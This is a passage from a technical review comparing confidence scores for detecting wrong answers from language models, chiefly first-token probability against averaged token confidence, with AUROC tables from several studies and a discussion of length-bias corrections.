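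| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.758 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| Mean | | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence did best in five of the six rows and trailed stated confidence by 0.002 in the sixth. Its average lead over agreement in meaning was 0.036 on PopQA and 0.016 on TriviaQA. Gabriel and Wang suggest that TriviaQA's longer and more varied answers give the sampling methods more information.

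Gabriel and Wang tested these gaps by resampling the 1,000 questions with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the AUROCs each time. The first-token score was significantly better (p < 0.05) than agreement in meaning in three of the six rows: Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA. If we divide the 0.05 cut-off by six to correct for multiple tests, only the two PopQA results remain significant. Gabriel and Wang accordingly describe the first-token score as matching agreement in meaning, not as uniformly better. This is still a good result, because agreement in meaning requires eleven answers to each question and the first-token score requires one.

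Part of the first token's advantage may come from its finer scale. With ten samples, an agreement score can take only eleven values, so many answers tie. Suppose a model would repeat one answer in 97% of samples and another in 90%. About a quarter of the time, all ten samples would agree for both answers, giving them the same agreement score. The first-token score varies continuously, so it could still differ between them.

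The first-word column supports this explanation. Agreement on the first word and the first-token score use nearly the same part of the answer, yet their mean AUROCs are 0.752 and 0.820. Coarse counting probably accounts for some of that gap. The rest may come from using entropy, which also reflects how the model spreads probability over other openings. The comparison with sampling doesn't isolate the value of the first token, and more samples might narrow the gap.

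The agreement scores test the later words more fairly, because they all use the same ten samples and are equally coarse. Mean AUROC rose from 0.752 for the first word to 0.782 for the first three words and 0.791 for the full text. The full text scored higher than the first word for every model on both sets of questions, with the largest gain, from 0.632 to 0.718, for Mistral on TriviaQA. So the later words contain some information about correctness that the first word lacks. For example, if every sample begins with "Henry" but some continue with "Fielding" and others with "James", the model's uncertainty shows only in the second word.

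Gabriel and Wang also combined the first-token score with agreement in meaning, using logistic regression. The two scores had a mean correlation of 0.67, and adding agreement raised AUROC by 0.021 on average. The gain was again largest for Mistral on TriviaQA, at 0.045. They treat these gains as small and conclude that the first token captures most of the information that sampling provides. But the average gain is nearly as large as the first token's mean lead over agreement in meaning, 0.027, so if that lead matters in practice, the information missing from the first-token score does too.

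Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from the same family as one of the tested models, marked the answers, and Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that it may have favoured Qwen's. The results for Llama and Mistral don't have this problem. Gabriel and Wang published the work in the proceedings of a workshop on trustworthy AI in September 2026.

More seriously, they tested neither average confidence nor sequence probability, though both can be computed from the token probabilities of the greedy answer they had already generated. They list sequence likelihood among the baselines they left out. Without these comparisons, the mean AUROC of 0.820 shows that the first token is a good detector but not that it is better than the average.

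### Does the first-token score change with length?

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a score that merely fell with length could appear to detect errors. Gabriel and Wang checked for this by correlating the first-token score with the number of tokens in the answer, then repeating the calculation after removing the effect of correctness. Because each answer is either right or wrong, this means measuring its score and length relative to the averages for its group.

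| Questions | Model | Raw correlation | Correlation with correctness controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | −0.11 | −0.05 |

When right answers are compared only with right answers, and wrong with wrong, the correlation between answer length and first-token confidence almost disappears on PopQA. Longer answers there had lower scores mainly because more of them were wrong. On TriviaQA, Llama and Mistral keep a correlation of about −0.18, so their longer answers still tend to have a less certain first token.

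This can't be the mechanism that raises the average, because the model chooses the first token before it writes the rest. More likely, some questions lead to both an uncertain start and a long answer. Rare names, for example, tend to take more tokens and are harder to recall.

The remaining correlation of −0.18 is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the score. It also runs in the opposite direction to the average's usual bias. With one threshold for all answers, a first-token detector would flag slightly too many long correct answers.

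The check uses a linear correlation, which can miss a curved relation, such as a score that falls only for the longest answers. Gabriel and Wang also didn't calculate the same correlation for average confidence, so their figures don't show how much length bias a developer would remove by switching to first-token confidence.

### Other models and questions

Three models of similar size are limited evidence for a general claim. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the paper on first-token cueing, extends the test to 16 instruction-tuned models from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 13,635 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, another collection of factual questions. A larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers. The table gives the AUROC of first-token entropy for each model.

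| Family | AUROC by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 0.633; 1B: 0.668; 4B: 0.757; 12B: 0.778; 27B: 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 0.773; 3B: 0.819; 8B: 0.809; 70B: 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.729; 1.5B: 0.801; 3B: 0.758; 7B: 0.738; 14B: 0.704; 32B: 0.761; 72B: 0.752 |

The mean AUROC is 0.755, and every model is well above chance. Larger models don't reliably have more informative first tokens. In the Qwen family, the 1.5B model has the highest AUROC and the 14B model has the lowest. The two weakest results overall come from the smallest Gemma models, which answered few questions correctly.

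These figures pool three collections of unequal difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 77% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 40% of those from NQ-Open. If its first-token confidence is generally higher on the easier collection, the pooled AUROC partly reflects how well confidence distinguishes the collections. This makes the pooled figures hard to compare with Gabriel and Wang's results, which are calculated separately for each collection.

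The same paper gives a reason why the first token should work on such questions. On average across the 16 models, the model had chosen the first token of the reference answer in only 7.4% of errors. In most of the other errors, the answer probably went wrong at its first token.

Seo and colleagues tested a wider range of questions and scored answers by the mean probability of the top n candidates. HotpotQA requires a model to combine facts, ParaRel covers fixed kinds of fact such as a person's field of work, and Explain contains requests to explain a named subject. In the rows marked "new domains", the test questions came from different subject areas than the questions used to choose n. Seo and colleagues report the following AUROCs for two Llama 3 models, with the ordinary prompt and with the instruction to answer in one word.

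| Questions | 8B, ordinary prompt | 8B, one-word prompt | 70B, ordinary prompt | 70B, one-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| ParaRel | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Explain | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The one-word prompt raised AUROC in every comparison here except the 8B model on ParaRel. On Explain, AUROC was at chance with the ordinary prompt, which fits the finding that most of those replies began with the subject's name. The one-word prompt raised it to between 0.57 and 0.63, which is still weak.

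An AUROC above 0.5 can also overstate how much the score reflects the model's knowledge, because some kinds of question are harder than others. Seo and colleagues trained a predictor whose only input was a small separate model's representation of the question's text. For the 8B model's answers, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.67 on Mintaka, 0.83 on ParaRel and 0.69 on Explain. With the ordinary prompt, first-token confidence had a lower AUROC on all three.

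The ranking changed when the test questions came from new domains. On ParaRel, the question-only predictor fell to 0.58 and a neural network trained on the 8B model's internal activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, while the first token with the one-word prompt reached 0.73. A first-token score is barely fitted to the training questions, so it depends less on their domain. The advantage didn't extend to long explanations, where the network trained on activations scored 0.69 on new domains and the first token scored 0.62.

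### The first token and the average on the same answers

To compare the two scores directly, researchers have to calculate both for the same answers and use the same correctness labels. Seo and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B on Mintaka. They averaged confidence over the first token, then the first two tokens, and so on, and correlated each average with correctness. The correlation tended to fall as they included more tokens.

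The argument for the first token predicts this result, but it comes from one model and one set of questions. It is also a correlation, not an AUROC, so it can't be converted into a difference in how well the scores rank answers. Seo and colleagues accept that using more tokens should in principle help, because more tokens contain more information.

*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison. It proposes its own confidence score and also tests 19 existing ones on the same answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks are MLQA (questions in several languages), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), TriviaQA, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the AUROCs of seven of the existing scores, with entropy reversed so that low entropy counts as high confidence.

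| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.674 |
| Average confidence | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Sequence probability | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| Mean entropy, all tokens | 0.697 | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.626 | 0.734 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.613 | 0.735 |
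| Mean entropy, first few tokens | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.629 | 0.734 |
| Mean entropy, last few tokens | 0.600 | 0.801 | 0.722 | 0.553 | 0.669 |

First-token probability beat average confidence by 0.023 AUROC on TriviaQA but did worse on the other three tasks. TriviaQA is the only task that resembles the questions on which Gabriel and Wang tested their score. The lead there is modest. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval around a single AUROC of 0.8 is nearly ±0.03, although the difference between two scores on the same answers can usually be estimated more precisely.

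The losses on the other tasks also need careful interpretation, because Xu and colleagues used the first generated token, which in a worked solution is often part of a stock opening. Language may explain part of the poor result on MLQA. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reports that, under Qwen2.5's tokeniser, the first token of the reference answer is a single character for 31% of English answers, but for 78% of Chinese and 88% of Russian ones in a multilingual collection. A single character is often compatible with many answers. On TruthfulQA, the gap of 0.029 could easily be due to chance, since only 86 of the 817 answers were correct.

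Averaging over the first few tokens avoids much of this weakness. The mean entropy of these tokens had the same AUROC as first-token probability on TriviaQA and a much higher one on MLQA and SVAMP. It was also better than the mean entropy of the last few tokens on all four tasks, most clearly on MLQA and TriviaQA. The beginning of an answer therefore seems to contain more information about correctness than the end, even where the first token alone doesn't predict correctness well.

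Xu and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the token probabilities within each answer. On TriviaQA, the line's slope had an AUROC of 0.254 as a confidence score, so when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher slope about 75% of the time. This would happen if a wrong name began with an uncertain token and continued with predictable ones. A right answer often starts near certainty, so its probabilities have little room to rise. The pattern was weaker in arithmetic (0.360) and weakest on the other two tasks (0.434 and 0.439).

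The paper repeats three of the tasks with seven more models. On TriviaQA, the existing score with the best AUROC was first-token probability for three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen3 32B), sequence probability for two, and the highest entropy of any token for the other two. Average confidence was not the best for any model. In arithmetic, first-token probability was not the best for any model either. The paper reports only which existing score did best in each case, so the margins over average confidence may be small.

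### Is the problem the later tokens or the division by length?

In the table from Xu and colleagues, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, against 0.806 for the first token and 0.783 for the average. Sequence probability includes every later token, as average confidence does, but doesn't divide by length. If the later tokens had mainly added noise, sequence probability should also have done worse than the first token. It didn't, which suggests that the average did worse because it divides by length.

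On TriviaQA, the sequence probability and the first token's probability separate right from wrong answers about equally well. The one-choice model predicts this, because the later tokens are nearly certain and so leave the sequence probability close to the first token's. Neither score divides by answer length.

However, sequence probability may do well partly because of how the answers were marked. When Xu and colleagues removed answer length from a trained version of their own score, its mean AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.757, so length helped to predict which answers counted as correct. The model may really have made more errors in long answers, or the marking may have favoured short ones. Sequence probability would benefit in both cases, and its lead of 0.118 over the average on MLQA is large enough that the second possibility is worth checking.

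*On the Tip of the Tongue* tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and found that first-token entropy predicted correctness nearly as well as the mean entropy of the whole answer, while entropy at the second or third token did much worse. The average was slightly better here, but Xu and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen2.5 7B. Both results are compatible with a small difference that depends on the model, the prompt and how answers are marked. In both, most of the useful information is at the start, and adding the rest of a short answer changes little.

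In the same paper's cueing experiments, four models continued a correct first token with lower entropy than an incorrect one in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would be 50%. Both tokens began the same type of answer and had similar probabilities, so the later tokens contain some evidence about truth that the first token's probability doesn't.

That evidence is less useful for the errors a model makes by itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took questions on which greedy decoding had chosen the wrong first character and made the model continue from the correct one instead. The new continuation had lower entropy than the model's own wrong answer in only 39.9% of cases, so the model was usually more certain after a wrong opening than after the right one. A detector that averages in the later tokens will tend to treat this certainty as evidence that the wrong answer is correct.

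For short factual answers, the case for preferring the first token to the average is plausible but weak. It rests on a falling correlation in one experiment and a lead of 0.023 in another, and in a third the average was slightly ahead. When the answer comes after other text, the evidence favours the average. Braun and colleagues found the same with reasoning models, where the first generated token performed close to chance and the mean log-probability did better. Neither that test nor the one by Xu and colleagues located the first token of the answer before scoring it, so both may underestimate how well a score based on that token could work in longer responses.

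Gabriel and Wang have released their code and the results for each question. One greedy answer from each of the three models to each of their 2,000 questions would be enough to compare the first-token score, the average and the sequence probability. Comparing them separately among answers of equal length would also show how much of any difference comes from dividing by length.

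## When does the first token mislead?

A first-token score can be too high when a later token determines the answer, or too low when several tokens can begin the same answer. It can also mislead when the first token comes before the answer itself, or when the model gives a wrong answer high probability. Averaging over all the tokens catches some of the cases where a later token matters, and removes the need to locate the answer. It doesn't add up the probabilities of different openings to the same answer, and it is little better at detecting confident errors.

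### When the choice comes later

Suppose the right answer is Adam Smith, but the model writes "Adam Levine". It gives "Adam" a probability of 0.90, then "Levine" 0.50 and "Smith" 0.45 (illustrative numbers). The first-token confidence is 0.90, but that token is the same for both names. The average confidence, taken as the geometric mean of the two token probabilities, is 0.67, which reflects some of the uncertainty about the surname. If "Levine" had a probability of 0.98, the average would be 0.94, and both scores would be high despite the error.

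Yeom and colleagues counted errors of this kind in nine instruction-tuned models, each answering 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They selected the wrong answers for which the tokens that can begin the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. In about 80% of these, the model's first token fitted the right answer but the continuation was wrong. The table shows these errors as a share of all wrong answers, how often their second token also fitted, and the mean entropy at the second token.

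| Model | Share of all wrong answers | Second token also fits | Entropy if second token fits | Entropy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 14% | 44% | 0.45 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 14% | 36% | 0.57 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20% | 67% | 0.35 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 72% | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35% | 77% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 59% | 0.61 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 72% | 0.38 | 1.82 |
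| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 64% | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 83% | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Small models often had high uncertainty at the token where their answer diverged from the right one, with an entropy of 3.19, about what 24 equally likely tokens would give. An average over the answer would include that uncertainty. The largest models showed much less, with an entropy of 0.43, which corresponds to a split of roughly 85 to 15 between two tokens. In about 80% of their errors of this kind, the second token still fitted the right answer and was nearly certain, so any uncertainty would have to appear at the third token or later, where Yeom and colleagues didn't measure it.

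Averaging therefore detects a late choice only if the model assigns that choice a low probability and few high-probability tokens follow. With six more tokens at 0.98, the uncertain "Adam Levine" answer would average 0.89 instead of 0.67.

The shares in the table overstate the problem for a detector, because a right opening with a probability of 0.25 would still get a low first-token score. In 262 of Qwen3.5 9B's 2,117 wrong answers, the openings of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.8. These are the errors most likely to escape a first-token score, and they make up 12% of the model's wrong answers, about half the 25% in the table.

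Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. Llama 3.1 8B got 32.8% of the questions right here, but in the study of first-token cueing, where a language model judged the answers, it got 77% right on TriviaQA and 40% on NQ-Open. Yeom and colleagues marked answers by searching them for an accepted name. This method would mark a right answer wrong if its form was unlisted, and would often count it as an error whose first token matched a listed name. They give "George Washington Carver" as an example of such an error, where the right answer is George Washington. But "George Washington Carver" contains the accepted name, so the search should have marked it right.

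Other counts are lower. In the cueing study, models had chosen the first token of the reference answer in 7.4% of errors on average. *On the Tip of the Tongue* by Ruscio and Thompson, an intervention study with the same main title as the cueing study, tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. Only 15 to 20 wrong answers per model began with the expected token, or 3.5% to 5% of all wrong answers. Counting any accepted first token raises the share to between 5% and 8%.

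Huang and colleagues examined 500 wrong answers from each of two models, all with an average confidence of at least 0.95. The right answer's first token was the model's top choice in about 2% of the PopQA errors for both models. On TriviaQA, the figure was 7% for Mistral-7B and 12% for Qwen3 8B. The kind of question seems to matter, but it probably doesn't fully explain the difference from Yeom and colleagues' figures.

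### Forcing the right first token

Ruscio and Thompson tested directly whether the right first token leads to the right answer. A model's raw score for a token depends on how strongly the model's final internal state points in that token's direction. For each question where another token had outscored the right first token, they changed the state so that it pointed towards the right token as strongly as it typically did when the model succeeded. They made this change only at the first step, then let the model continue.

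The edit usually produced the right first token, but only about a third of the full answers were right. Depending on the model, at least 47% to 59% of the edited answers began with the right token and ended wrong. These figures are the difference between the two rates, which is a minimum because some right answers begin with a different accepted token. The results come from the corrected version of the paper, since an earlier version contained an error in how it read the final state.

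When the same models produced the expected first token without help, 76% to 88% of the full answers were right. A model that produces the right first token by itself usually has enough information to finish the name, while the edit supplies only that token. The experiment shows that the first token doesn't determine the rest of the answer, but it is weak evidence of how often a detector will encounter wrong answers that begin correctly. The counts of unedited answers are better evidence of that.

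Choices made after the first token also don't give the average a visible overall advantage on short answers. For Qwen3.5 9B, Yeom and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.812 for the log-probability of the first token and 0.806 for the mean over all tokens. Another of their tables gives 0.806 for the probability of the generated token, so it is uncertain which score does better. The answers were only one to three tokens long, which leaves little room for the scores to differ.

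### When one answer has several openings

A first-token score can be too low when a model divides its probability among several ways of starting the same answer. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and all the right answer's openings totaled 0.501. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a different answer, because it had the highest probability of any single token, at 0.312.

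In this case the low score is useful, because the answer is wrong and a detector should flag it. A false alarm could occur if "Mos" were slightly less likely. If its probability were 0.20, the model would write "Saint" and probably go on to give the right answer, but the first-token score would be 0.244, about half the probability that the model assigned to the cathedral.

Such false alarms seem to be uncommon in at least one tuned model. Qwen3.5 9B gave 883 right answers, and in 840 of them the openings of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. Across those 840, the total averaged about 0.79 and the most likely opening alone averaged 0.78, which left very little for the other openings.

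Yeom and colleagues also calculated an effective number of openings,

(Σ p)² / Σ p²,

where p is the probability of each token that can begin the right answer. The result is 1 if one token has all of that probability and 2 if two tokens share it equally. It is about 2.8 in the Saint Basil's example, but the median over the 840 right answers was 1.02.

Large tuned models don't make many of their errors because the right answer's probability is split among several possible first tokens, either. Yeom and colleagues examined cases in which those tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2 but the model chose a token outside that group. In the tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, one token typically had nearly all of the right answer's probability, and the chosen token typically had 1.65 times as much in Qwen and 1.45 times as much in Llama.

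They then grouped the 50 most likely tokens and chose the group with the highest total. This corrected only 1.8% of these errors in the tuned Qwen model and 2.4% in the tuned Llama model, compared with 6.7% and 5.7% in the untuned versions. The problem in the Saint Basil's example therefore mainly affects small or untuned models.

Averaging can prevent a false alarm of this kind without removing its cause. Suppose three tokens at 0.98 follow "Saint". The average rises from 0.244 to 0.69, and the right answer may now pass the threshold. But a wrong answer that begins with "Mos" at 0.312 and continues with three tokens at 0.98 rises to 0.74. Neither score includes the probability that the model gave to "St" or "C", since an average uses only the tokens in the spelling that the model wrote.

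### When other words come first

In a full-sentence reply, a detector must first locate the answer, and the step with the highest entropy does not reliably mark its position. When Yeom and colleagues aligned their 500 full-sentence replies from Qwen3.5 9B at the answer, the average entropy peaked there, but in most individual replies entropy was highest somewhere else.

A sentence can contain several choices, and the one that identifies the answer needn't be the most uncertain. In one of their examples, entropy rises when the model names Britain and again when it names Nicola, with almost certain tokens in between. A program that scored the token with the highest entropy could score the choice of country instead of the choice of person. In other replies, it could score a choice of phrasing.

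Even at the right position, a score may not be useful. At the positions that Yeom and colleagues marked by hand, wrong replies had somewhat higher entropy than right ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The probability of the written token also differed little, apparently averaging 0.78 in wrong replies and 0.89 in right ones.

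The paper is inconsistent about what the model favoured at that position. In the main text, the openings of the right answer have an average probability of 0.77 even in wrong replies. This would mean that most wrong replies began correctly and went wrong later, so a first-token score would miss many of them. In an appendix, the same quantity is near zero, which would mean that the model rarely favoured a correct opening. These results have opposite implications for a detector, and the published figures don't show which is correct.

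Average confidence includes every token, so it can be computed without locating the start of the answer. This helps to explain why it beat the confidence of the first generated token in tests by Braun and colleagues on reasoning models and by Xu and colleagues on worked arithmetic solutions. But averaging also dilutes the signal from the answer's first token. Suppose right and wrong replies of ten tokens differed only at that token, with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.78. Their geometric means would differ by about 1%, and a slightly unusual choice of words elsewhere in the reply could easily outweigh that.

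### When the model is confident and wrong

The remaining failure affects both scores. Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA with greedy decoding. The table counts the wrong answers with an average confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show the percentage of answers at or above that cut-off that were wrong.

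| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Increase | Wrong above 0.95, before | Wrong above 0.95, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 4% | 23% |

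After post-training, confident right answers became about 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, but confident errors increased by a much larger factor. If a developer had accepted every answer with confidence above 0.95, 3% to 4% of the accepted answers would have been wrong before post-training and 11% to 26% after it.

Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 98.6% as false, including claims that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars* and that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. The size of the increase is less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3 8B, one table shows a rise from 50 to 1,768 and another from 92 to 924. Every version of the figures shows at least a tenfold increase when the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format.

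### Did the answers simply get longer?

Since the measure is an average, post-training could raise it by making answers longer. When Huang and colleagues replaced the chat format with a bare question and "A:", confident errors became less common in all three models tested this way, but were still 4.1 to 13.7 times as common as before post-training. Changing the prompt can change both the length and wording of an answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

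Their check on length uses Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers published the model from each stage of training, and these models all answered the same 22,267 questions.

| Stage | Mean tokens, right answers | Mean tokens, wrong answers | Confident errors | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 2.5 | 2.6 | 63 | 3.625 |
| After training on example answers | 3.1 | 3.3 | 258 | 2.818 |
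| After training on preferences | 3.2 | 3.5 | 621 | 2.150 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 3.0 | 3.2 | 852 | 1.936 |

Huang and colleagues describe length as strictly controlled at about 3.2 tokens, but the original model's answers were shorter. This difference is probably too small to explain much of the more than thirteenfold increase in confident errors. If all later tokens are certain, an average of 0.95 requires a first-token probability of 0.88 at 2.6 tokens and 0.85 at 3.2.

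In the later stages, from the second row to the last, wrong answers became slightly shorter, yet confident errors more than tripled. Length therefore can't be the main cause of the increase in this series. It may still contribute in the five main comparisons, which involve other models and prompts.

A second series, built on Mistral-7B, shows that length can badly distort the comparison. At a cut-off of 0.95, the full-sentence model made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the original model. At 0.80, it made 1,473 and the original made 1,341. After preference training, wrong replies averaged 40.9 tokens, and confident errors at the 0.95 cut-off rose to 655. A reply of that length can average 0.95 with a first-token confidence as low as 0.12 if every other token is certain.

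First-token entropy isn't averaged over the answer, so its decline supports the idea that post-training makes the model more confident in its first token. The evidence is stronger in the Tülu series, where the answers were short and the first generated token was probably part of the answer in most cases. In the Mistral series, entropy fell from 3.148 to 0.698, but long replies often begin with a stock phrase, and some of the fall may reflect certainty about that phrase. Both figures also include right and wrong answers, so they don't directly measure confidence in errors.

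Yeom and colleagues measured the probability of a single token, and only in wrong answers. They selected cases where the wrong answer's token beat the right answer even though the right answer's opening tokens had a probability of at least 0.2. In these cases, the wrong token's mean probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. It stayed near 0.30 in untuned models of both families at every size. These probabilities are well below 0.95, partly because the selection leaves at least 0.2 for the right answer. Answer length can't have produced the trend, because each probability is for one token.

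They also found that the generated token's probability was a weaker detector in the two largest tuned models (AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.72) than in the smaller ones (0.74 to 0.83). This would be consistent with larger models making confident errors more often. But the cueing study found no such decline in the Llama family, where first-token entropy had its highest AUROC, 0.832, in the 70B model.

### Can either score catch confident errors?

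A short answer with a high average must also have a confident first token, so most confident errors in the Tülu series would also get a high first-token score. In a longer answer, the first token could have low confidence even when the average is high.

Huang and colleagues compared the scores on two tuned models' answers that had already passed the 0.95 cut-off. The table gives the accuracy of the answers left after a detector discards the least confident 20% or 30%.

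| Model | Keep all | Discard 20% by average | Discard 20% by first token | Discard 30% by average | Discard 30% by first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.8% | 79.3% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

Both scores still contain some information, but discarding almost a third of the answers leaves about one in five of the rest wrong. The average does slightly better in every comparison, even though the cut-off had already restricted it to values between 0.95 and 1. On these answers, at least, switching to the first token wouldn't have uncovered errors that the average missed.

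Sampling more answers didn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers at moderate randomness, Mistral-7B kept giving the same wrong answer for 68% of its confident errors, and Qwen3 8B did so for 72%. Agreement among the samples distinguished confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 and 0.516, respectively.

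## Which scores lie between the first token and the average?

When a model is unsure of even one token in a wrong answer, a detector's score has to reflect that doubt, however many easy tokens surround it. One approach keeps the average but removes its trend with length. Others take the lowest token probability in the answer, score only the answer's opening or the name in it, or give some tokens more weight than others.

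### Removing the trend with length

Vashurin and colleagues, who measured the fall in average uncertainty as outputs get longer, also propose a correction for it. They collect a set of outputs from the model and fit a straight line to the uncertainty score u against the number of tokens T:

û = αT + β.

The corrected score is the residual, u − û, which is high when an output is more uncertain than usual for its length. Fitting the line requires no correctness labels, and the correction adds almost no computation.

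If longer outputs really are worse, removing the whole trend discards useful evidence. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests one reason why wrong answers may run long: an early mistake can lead the model into further mistakes and more words. For tasks of this kind, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, this time to quality q:

q̂ = δT + γ.

The corrected score is then u − û − q̂. In arithmetic, quality falls with length, so subtracting q̂ gives long solutions higher uncertainty scores relative to short ones. This version needs quality labels for the training outputs, and uncertainty and quality must be on comparable scales because the formula gives both lines equal weight.

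The table shows the average gain from the correction, on Vashurin and colleagues' scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking). They removed the whole trend for translation and used the version with the quality line for summaries and arithmetic.

| Task and quality measure | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, COMET | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
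| Translation, XCOMET | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Translation, MetricX | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Summaries, AlignScore | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, accuracy | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The correction's gains in translation varied with the data set. For Llama 3.1 8B and COMET, the mean log-probability improved from 0.37 to 0.53 on the 2014 Russian–English set but stayed at 0.52 on the Finnish–English set, where it had no significant length trend to remove. Under XCOMET, the correction made mean token entropy slightly worse on Finnish–English for all three models. XCOMET scores rose with length on that set, so the correction may have removed a trend that was partly justified.

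In arithmetic, the mean log-probability improved from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma. Some of this gain comes from the quality line, which in effect uses length to predict which solutions are wrong. The sum did not improve, probably because it already rose with length.

Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves instead of the straight line. Cubic curves worked about as well, but quadratic ones often did worse. With COMET on the Czech–English set, for example, mean token entropy scored 0.58 with a line, 0.46 with a quadratic and 0.59 with a cubic. This is odd because a quadratic can reproduce any straight line. The paper doesn't explain the result.

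The quality line also depends on how the outputs were scored. *Penalizing Length* (2025) finds a length bias in trained models that estimate translation quality, including larger ones. Retraining a version of MetricX to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors reduced the bias in texts of more than three segments. A quality line fitted to biased scores would put some of that bias back into the corrected uncertainty.

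### Four corrected answers

Vashurin and colleagues didn't test the correction on short answers, but the running example shows what it would do to them. The first token has a probability of 0.80 in the right answers and 0.30 in the wrong ones, and every later token has a probability of 0.98. Uncertainty is the negative mean log-probability, and the fitted line is û = 0.80 − 0.087T.

| Answer | Uncertainty | Fitted value | Residual |
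|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1 token | 0.22 | 0.71 | −0.49 |
| Wrong, 1 token | 1.20 | 0.71 | +0.49 |
| Right, 8 tokens | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Wrong, 8 tokens | 0.17 | 0.11 | +0.06 |

Before the correction, the long wrong answer is less uncertain than the short right one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Afterwards, a threshold of zero separates all four answers. The correction removes the shift with length, but the residuals are still eight times as far apart for one-token answers as for eight-token answers. If a developer raised the threshold to 0.10 to avoid false alarms on short answers, the detector would miss the long wrong answer. A little variation in the later tokens could have the same effect.

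One remedy is to divide each residual by the typical size of residuals at that length. In the example, all four residuals would become −1 or +1. With real answers, a developer would need enough examples at each length to estimate that size.

Another option is to correct the sum instead of the average. The summed uncertainties are 0.22 and 1.20 at one token and 0.36 and 1.35 at eight, so the residuals are −0.49 and +0.49 at both lengths. The correction works here because each answer contains one uncertain choice. Translations contain many, so the spread of their sums can grow with length. On the German–English set from 2014, the corrected sum scored 0.49 under COMET for Llama, compared with 0.51 for the corrected mean log-probability and 0.56 for the corrected entropy.

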